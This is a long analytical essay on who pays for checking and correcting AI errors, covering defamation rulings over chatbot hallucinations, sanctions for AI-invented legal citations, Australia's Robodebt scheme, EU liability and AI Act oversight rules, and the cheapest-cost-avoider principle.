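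According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason found ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" its user, Riehl, about inaccurate output. She concluded that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed ChatGPT's summary without trying to verify it.

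*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length the judge's other reasons for ruling against Walters. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent things. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it took. Walters also offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

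Riehl's checking protected Walters's reputation and also helped OpenAI's defence. Riehl was not a party to the case, so nobody had to consider the value of the 90 minutes spent checking.

Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in suing over AI output. Walters had made the same objection before the ruling, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story by saying it may not be true, and argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not end liability. But the ruling is narrower than that, since it comes from a trial court and concerns an experienced user who had seen ChatGPT invent things before and already doubted this answer.

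A general warning also does little to reduce the work, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court took the opposite view of users' duty to check. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription traps that other firms ran. Google argued that users could follow the links to the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The judges answered that the summary was complete in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs.

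TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* adds that the court considered it feasible for Google to check a summary against the pages it draws on. If Google did this once, readers would not each have to do it themselves, much as viewers don't each have to work around caption errors once a video's uploader has fixed them.

The Munich ruling may be a weaker guide to the legal effect of warnings than it seems. Google now ends its summaries with a line in small grey type saying that AI responses may include mistakes. TCI Law notes that the judgment doesn't make clear whether the line was there at the time. A prominent warning at the top might have led to a different result. The ruling is also a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

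### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts hold lawyers to a much stricter duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer has this duty whether or not the software is reliable, so a chatbot's warning label doesn't change it.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that such filings waste the opposing party's time and money, as well as the court's time. The money judges order lawyers to pay doesn't always go to the people whose time was wasted.

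| Case | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | $5,000 | the court |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | $31,100 | the opposing party |
| *Ayinde v. Haringey* (London, 2025) | £4,000 | the opposing party |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) | $10,000 | the court |

In *Mata*, the airline had not asked for its costs. In *Lacey*, most of the money reimbursed the insurer State Farm for the fees of the retired judge handling the dispute, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's lawyers' bills. The English judge in *Ayinde* made a "wasted costs" order, which is meant to repay the side that had to do unnecessary work.

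In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The appeal court declined to award the other side its legal fees because that side's lawyers had not reported the fake citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. The judges and their staff checked the citations, at public expense.

Rule 11 also makes compensation difficult. If the other side hasn't requested sanctions, a judge can only order a penalty payable to the court. To get its fees under the rule, the other side has to request them by motion, and the offending lawyer then has 21 days to withdraw the brief and avoid the sanction. An opponent who spent three hours searching for cases that don't exist may therefore spend even longer trying to recover the cost and still get nothing. Judges have other powers to award costs, but they don't have to use them.

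### People who have to disprove an error

Walters did not have to correct ChatGPT's story himself because Riehl recognized that it was false. Other people and companies have had to correct false statements that they did not request and could not edit.

Customers cancelled contracts with Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company tried to correct the claims with Google's tools, failed, and then sued for defamation. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

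The activist Robert Starbuck says he began complaining to Google in December 2023, when its chatbot tied him to a white supremacist. He complained again in public in February 2024, and wrote to the company's legal department twice in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, including an invented criminal record and accusations of sexual assault. A Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026.

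At that stage the court had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are. Google relied on *Walters* and on its own disclaimers. The judge replied that the Georgia court had evidence of what warnings the reader received, while she had none, and left the question for later. She also noted that Starbuck says he told Google about the problem beforehand. As a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His complaints can help prove this, so his work in finding the errors may have some legal value even though it did not get them corrected.

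The largest example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden income the whole time they were on benefits.

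Before Robodebt, staff looked into such mismatches and could get the details from employers. Under the scheme, people who received a letter had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips or bank statements several years old. The government could increase the number of letters from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week because it no longer did the checking that had limited its caseload.

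The government claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of this. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, some of the people affected fell into extreme debt, went without food or died by suicide.

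| What the government paid back or paid out | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of debts it had collected | about A$750 million |
| First class action settlement, distributed in 2022 | about A$112 million |
| Second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026 | A$475 million |

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that the second settlement is in addition to the first. The second settlement followed an appeal, which SBS reports drew on information that came out only at the Royal Commission. The government will also pay legal and administrative costs, bringing the total for the new settlement to A$548.5 million. AAP puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than the government had tried to collect.

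People also had to register to get compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave them until 6 March 2026, after which they would lose their right to claim. About 125,000 registered, which is 29% of the number of people with unlawful debts, though some of the others may not have been eligible. With that many registered, the average payment will be about A$3,800.

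The people who represented the group in court will each receive A$20,000 to A$25,000 for "inconvenience occurred over a number of years". This is close to payment for correction work, but only these few representatives will get it.

### Developers

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

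The directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The directive's list of compensable damage doesn't include lost time. Compensation covers the financial losses that follow from listed damage, so a patient who falls ill because an AI system got a dose wrong could claim lost wages as well as the cost of treatment. But a doctor who spends an hour finding the wrong dose before anyone takes it has no claim, because no injury occurred. Someone in Moffatt's position would have no claim either, because purely economic loss does not trigger liability, according to the directive's preamble.

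The rule on data comes closest to covering repair work. If faulty software destroys a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. But according to the preamble, there may be no financial loss if the owner can retrieve the data free of charge, for instance from a backup. The family probably could not claim for the time they spent restoring the files.

The directive gives warnings less weight than the Georgia court did. Its preamble says that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract. Courts can still reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so a manufacturer might argue that the user should have checked.

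The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In the liability model from Catalini and colleagues, the new product liability rules raise what a developer pays when an error injures someone, but don't change what it pays when an error wastes ten minutes of a customer's time.

### Does a duty to check say who pays for it?

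The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or authorities use to decide on benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

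These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those in the hiring and benefits examples, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act thus makes developers pay to make the output checkable and deployers pay the people who check it. But it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per decision. If a lender assigns one employee to oversee 1,000 automated credit decisions in an eight-hour day, that employee has about 29 seconds for each. A regulator could object that this isn't effective oversight, but the lender can't look up how much time would be enough. If the lender adds the oversight to someone's existing job, that person may end up doing it in unpaid overtime.

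The Act also offers little help to people who lose time because the oversight failed. According to TCI Law, the Munich court held that the Act did not apply to the publishers' claims because, so far, it only lets people complain to a regulator, in addition to the remedies they already have under other laws.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one of those other laws. Article 16 lets people have organisations correct inaccurate personal data about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for a human to review it, give their side and contest it. EU data protection authorities have advised that a human who merely rubber-stamps the output doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision.

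An organisation normally has to respond to these requests within a month and free of charge, so it pays for the reviewer's time. The person still has to notice the error, work out which right applies, write the request and collect the evidence. Article 82 of the GDPR allows compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, but an organisation that corrects the error promptly has usually not committed a breach, or at least not one worth suing over.

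The timing of the human check matters as much as whether the law requires one. If Australia had given every Robodebt recipient a right to human review, up to 433,000 people would have had to ask for it. A rule like the one for medical translations would have required an official to confirm each person's income with their employer before sending the letter.

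## Who should bear the cost, and what should deployers do about it?

US hospitals have to check critical machine translations before patients rely on them, while Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to check the government's arithmetic. Software produced the errors in both cases, but lawmakers and officials chose who had to find them. They can put the cost of correction on users, deployers, developers or the public, and there is a good argument for each.

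### The case for each of the four

Users know what they want the output for, so they can judge how much checking it needs. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose needs to check the answer, while someone who asks for gift ideas doesn't. If users bear the cost of errors, they have a reason to check as much as the stakes require. If somebody else paid for every mistake, careful users would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. This argument suits autocorrect, which typists can usually turn off, but not cases where someone else chose the tool, as with a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe or an employee whose manager picked the software.

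Deployers decide where to use a tool and how much to spend on review, and they keep the wages it saves. Employers generally have to answer for harm that their employees wrongly cause at work, even if the employer was careful. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the speech researcher Nguyen) make the case for treating AI agents the same way. A company then couldn't escape liability by replacing an employee with software and blaming the software's "autonomy". The argument is weaker for a deployer that saves nothing, such as a student who posts a video with automatic captions.

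Developers can fix an error once for everybody. If a change to a product saves each of a million users 30 seconds a week, it saves about 8,300 hours a week. Even if ten engineers worked on it for a year, users would recover those hours in just over two weeks. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument but excepts deliberate misuse, which users can avoid with almost no effort. Nguyen and colleagues also quote a 1944 opinion by the California judge Roger Traynor, who argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the expense "among the public as a cost of doing business". But a developer doesn't know the details of each deployment, such as an airline's refund policy or what a doctor said in the consulting room.

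The public could pay where a tool gives people access that the market would not provide. A company may never earn back the cost of making speech recognition work for a few thousand people with severe speech impairments. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, note that societies often want everyone to have a minimum of certain goods, such as education. If usable captions are one of these goods, taxpayers could fund them for videos that few people watch. But if taxpayers paid for every correction, developers and deployers would have less reason to prevent errors.

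### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi had already proposed a way to choose between such claims in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). His principle is that a cost should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, so as to minimise the total of the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important on the theory of accident law in fifty years.

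If bargaining were free, the principle would matter much less, because whoever bore the cost could pay the cheapest avoider to act. But a million viewers can't each negotiate with a video platform over two minutes. Calabresi and Melamed therefore want the law to put the cost on the cheapest avoider from the start. If nobody knows who that is, they would put the cost on whoever can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. This rule often favours making deployers pay, since an airline, unlike a passenger, can demand changes from its software supplier.

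The answer can differ for checking, repair and leftover harm. The table gives one reading of who should pay for each.

| Tool | Checking | Repair | Leftover harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions on a popular video | uploader | uploader | uploader |
| Captions on a video with few viewers | uploader, with help from the platform | uploader or a volunteer | viewers, unless the platform or the public pays |
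| Hospital dictation | hospital | hospital | hospital |
| Customer chatbot | company for its policies, customer for personal details | company | company, which may be able to claim against the developer |

An uploader who can hear is usually the cheapest avoider of caption errors. In the earlier example, a 40-minute edit was worth doing for 20 viewers who relied on the captions. If the platform cut the edit to 10 minutes by marking the lines with the lowest confidence scores, five viewers would be enough. With fewer than five, the principle leaves viewers to deal with the errors, at least if we count only minutes.

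Both a transcriptionist and the doctor should check dictated notes, on time that the hospital pays for. A transcriptionist with the recording can hear what the doctor said and costs far less per minute, but only the doctor knows what they meant to say. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, transcriptionists caught most of the serious errors, and doctors caught about half of the rest. The hospital should also bear the cost of harm from any remaining errors, because it chooses the software and how long staff get to review each note.

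A customer using a chatbot can easily check that it has the right travel date or type of electricity meter, but only the company knows whether the answer matches its policy, as in the Air Canada case. A customer who finds a wrong answer can phone an agent, but the next customer will get the same wrong answer unless the company corrects the source of the error.

Who should bear the cost depends on more than who can catch errors most cheaply. A patient's bilingual daughter could check a translated discharge sheet at no cost to the hospital, but US rules don't let hospitals require patients to bring their own interpreter. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth and other questions of justice as separate grounds for deciding who pays.

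The principle also works badly when the parties can't tell in advance whom a court will hold responsible. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa model this situation in *Least-Cost Avoidance* and find that both parties take too little care, because each one's precautions reduce the chance of liability for both. A developer and a deployer may each leave checking to the other for the same reason. Assigning the duty to check in advance, as the rule on medical translations does, avoids this problem.

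Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that the doctor, driver or loan officer nearest to an accident often looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the risks built into the system. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and manage those risks, for example by controlling the training data or the monitoring. This departs less from Calabresi than the title suggests, since Calabresi and Melamed also wanted costs to fall on the party best placed to weigh them against the benefits. But it does correct the common mistake of assuming that the person nearest to the accident is that party. A doctor may see one halved dose, while the developer of the scribe software can find out whether it halves doses regularly. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), scholars increasingly agree, with various caveats, that AI developers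 are the cheapest avoiders.

A company liable only for carelessness would also pay nothing for errors that got through despite the checks the law required, so it could ignore them when deciding how many tasks to automate. If it had to pay for all the remaining harm, it would have to take those errors into account.

### Responsibility without control

Another objection to putting the cost on whoever is nearest is that it is unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the system by absorbing the blame.

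One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make it worse, but they were acting on wrong information, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident.

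The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person conscripted to assist a machine a "reverse centaur", and a person whom a machine assists, such as a cyclist, a "centaur". In the introduction to his 2026 book, he gives the example of Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer who used a chatbot for a summer reading list that a newspaper published under his name in 2025. Ten of the fifteen books did not exist. Buscaglia took all the blame, but he had written most of a 64-page supplement, and Doctorow says a magazine would once have given one such list to three interns, an editor and a team of fact-checkers. He concludes that Buscaglia's job was "to absorb the blame for that chatbot's mistakes".

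Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of Whisper, which transcribed 30 or 40 hours of podcasts to help him find a quotation he remembered. He thinks the difference is that he could choose whether and how to use AI. Choice is part of it, but Doctorow also had far less to check. He had one quotation, and the transcript showed him where to find it in the recording, while Buscaglia had dozens of pages. Doctorow infers from the workload that the publisher set Buscaglia up to fail, but offers no evidence of what the publisher told Buscaglia.

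Experiments suggest that people readily blame the human who works with a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had about 1,800 people in four studies judge errors in bank lending when it was unclear which of two team members had caused them. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a person who worked with AI 7 to 14 points more responsible than one who worked with another human. They did this even when they imagined being that person.

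Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern among 199 mock jurors, of whom 36% put some fault on an AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that software can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the jurors gave at least part of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the deployer. One juror had put 15% of the fault on the AI, 40% on the deployer and 10% on the victim. When the AI was excluded, the juror put 30% on the deployer and 25% on the victim, which would reduce the victim's compensation. Much of the shift came from jurors raising everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for this, jurors shifted extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments.

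Blame can also discourage people from overruling the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people in which mock jurors judged hypothetical radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed. An unsure radiologist therefore has a reason to go along with the software, even though the radiologist is there to check it.

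*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) concludes from an experiment with 274 people overseeing a simulated drone that oversight should give people the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. This seems a reasonable condition for making anyone pay for leftover harm. A lender that gives an employee 29 seconds for each automated credit decision doesn't meet this condition, so the lender should pay for the errors the employee misses.

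### Would liability remove free tools?

The main objection to making deployers or developers bear the cost is that they may withdraw a free tool instead of paying. The University of California, Berkeley did something similar with its free lecture recordings. In 2016 the Justice Department found that many of them were inaccessible to disabled people, partly because of poor captions. In March 2017 the university announced that it would remove more than 20,000 recordings from public view.

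Berkeley estimated that captioning would cost $1 million or more, and said that people watched the older videos for less than eight minutes on average, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *More MOOC problems* (2017). The cost estimate is plausible because captioning companies charged $1 to $5 a minute, and 20,000 lectures would come to a million minutes if they lasted 50 minutes each. Seyfarth's *UC Berkeley To Remove More Than 20,000 Online Videos From Public Access* (2017) quotes the university giving another reason for removing the videos, which was to stop "pirates" from profiting from its teachers' work.

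James Gwartney, a legally blind economist at Florida State University, called the result "insanity" in an article in California Political Review. Disabled people lost access to the lectures along with everyone else, including any recordings they had been able to follow. WebAIM's *UC Berkeley Decision Results in Universal Inaccessibility* blames the university. The duty to caption predated the recordings, other campuses of the same university already had captioning programmes, and Berkeley could have captioned its videos gradually.

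In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Berkeley agreed to make all its future online content and most of its existing content accessible within three and a half years. It had evidently kept publishing, since Higher Ed Dive reports that a 2021 investigation found more than 20,000 of its YouTube videos with no captions or only automatic ones. The lawyer Minh Vu (2022) thinks officials set a long deadline because they feared a stricter one would lead to the permanent removal of content.

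The objection is therefore valid, but it's strongest for organisations that offer something for free on a small budget. Netflix captioned its whole library after a lawsuit and could spread the cost over its subscribers. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by phasing in a duty or making it depend on revenue or audience. Ohio State University (2025) tells its staff that the new federal accessibility rule requires documented progress, not the removal of material. Delay also does harm. Dhenin (2026), in *The Justice Department Just Shut Disabled People Out of Essential Online Services*, reports advocates' view that postponing that rule made tasks such as claiming unemployment benefits and voting much harder for disabled people.

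### What deployers can do

Paying for review time is the measure best supported by evidence, mainly from the hospitals where transcriptionists corrected the software's drafts. The deployer also has to limit the workload. If a check takes 6 minutes, one person can do at most 80 in an eight-hour day, so a manager who assigns 200 has in effect decided that most won't get a full check. Putting a duty on an organisation doesn't ensure that it pays for the work. *New ADA Title II Regulations* (Case, 2025), a University of Louisville guide, tells teaching staff that accessible course content is "your responsibility". Without extra hours or captioning staff, that moves the burden from the deaf student to the lecturer.

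Review time can also protect the reviewer from blame. In a mock-jury experiment, nearly 75% of jurors thought a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second look catches more errors.

A human fallback reduces repair costs if people can reach it easily. Google's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for designers, recommends that whoever takes over from a failed AI system should know what has happened and what to do next. A company can do this by passing the chat transcript to its agent, so the customer doesn't have to start again. But a fallback that people have to request will miss most errors. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging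 that the insurer UnitedHealth kept using an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool did not make coverage decisions. A deployer can avoid relying on requests by sending the cases it knows its system handles badly straight to a person.

When someone corrects an error, the correction should last and apply to everyone. A phone agent who corrects a chatbot's answer, for example, should also be able to correct the page that the chatbot draws on. After Microsoft updated its dictionary, Word flagged hardly any of the tested names, which is good evidence that this works. Someone has to approve the changes, though, because a few volunteers will add jokes or insults, as happened with YouTube's community captions.

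Accurate signals of uncertainty reduce checking by showing people where to look. In Ahuja's tests, citations and confidence levels halved the checking, but errors sometimes exceeded the agreed limit. A deployer should therefore test the signals on its own documents before letting staff skip any checks. Published error rates may make blame fairer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors judged radiologists less severely for contradicting the AI when the jurors knew how often it was wrong. Users can't report errors they don't notice, so Google also advises developers to run separate quality checks.

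Deployers can pay the people most likely to have trouble with a tool to test it before release. If the energy supplier had paid 50 customers with prepayment meters $30 an hour for two hours each, the test would have cost $3,000. The chatbot later took up 161 hours of such customers' time a month, worth about $3,200 at $20 an hour, so a test that led to a fix would have saved customers more than it cost within a month. Training speech software on recordings of the people it serves badly has greatly reduced its errors, but that is only indirect evidence for testing. A controlled comparison of products with and without paid testing would be stronger evidence.

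If developers published how long users spend correcting each tool's output, buyers could compare tools by the work they leave for users. Counting review and rework time reversed GDPval's ranking of models by speed, so these figures could change which tool a buyer chooses. Whether buyers would use them is unknown, and developers would have an incentive to measure correction time on easy tasks. A deployer can start by asking for correction times in its contracts and by timing corrections among a sample of its own users.

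Taxes are a poor fit for correction work because governments can't easily measure it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on AI could discourage harmful activity, compensate people who bear its costs and pay for oversight. They also warn that companies may pass a tax on to others. Utilities already meter the electricity that data centres use, but nobody meters the time people spend checking answers. A flat tax on each chatbot answer could raise money for captions or human help, but it would give developers no reason to reduce errors because the rate would be the same for accurate and error-prone systems.

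Insurance can cover the remaining harm, and an insurer that charges more for poorly checked systems gives deployers a reason to check them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but insurers are adding more exclusions as losses mount. Insurance does little to cover the time people spend on checking and repair, because a customer who loses ten minutes to a wrong answer seldom makes a claim.
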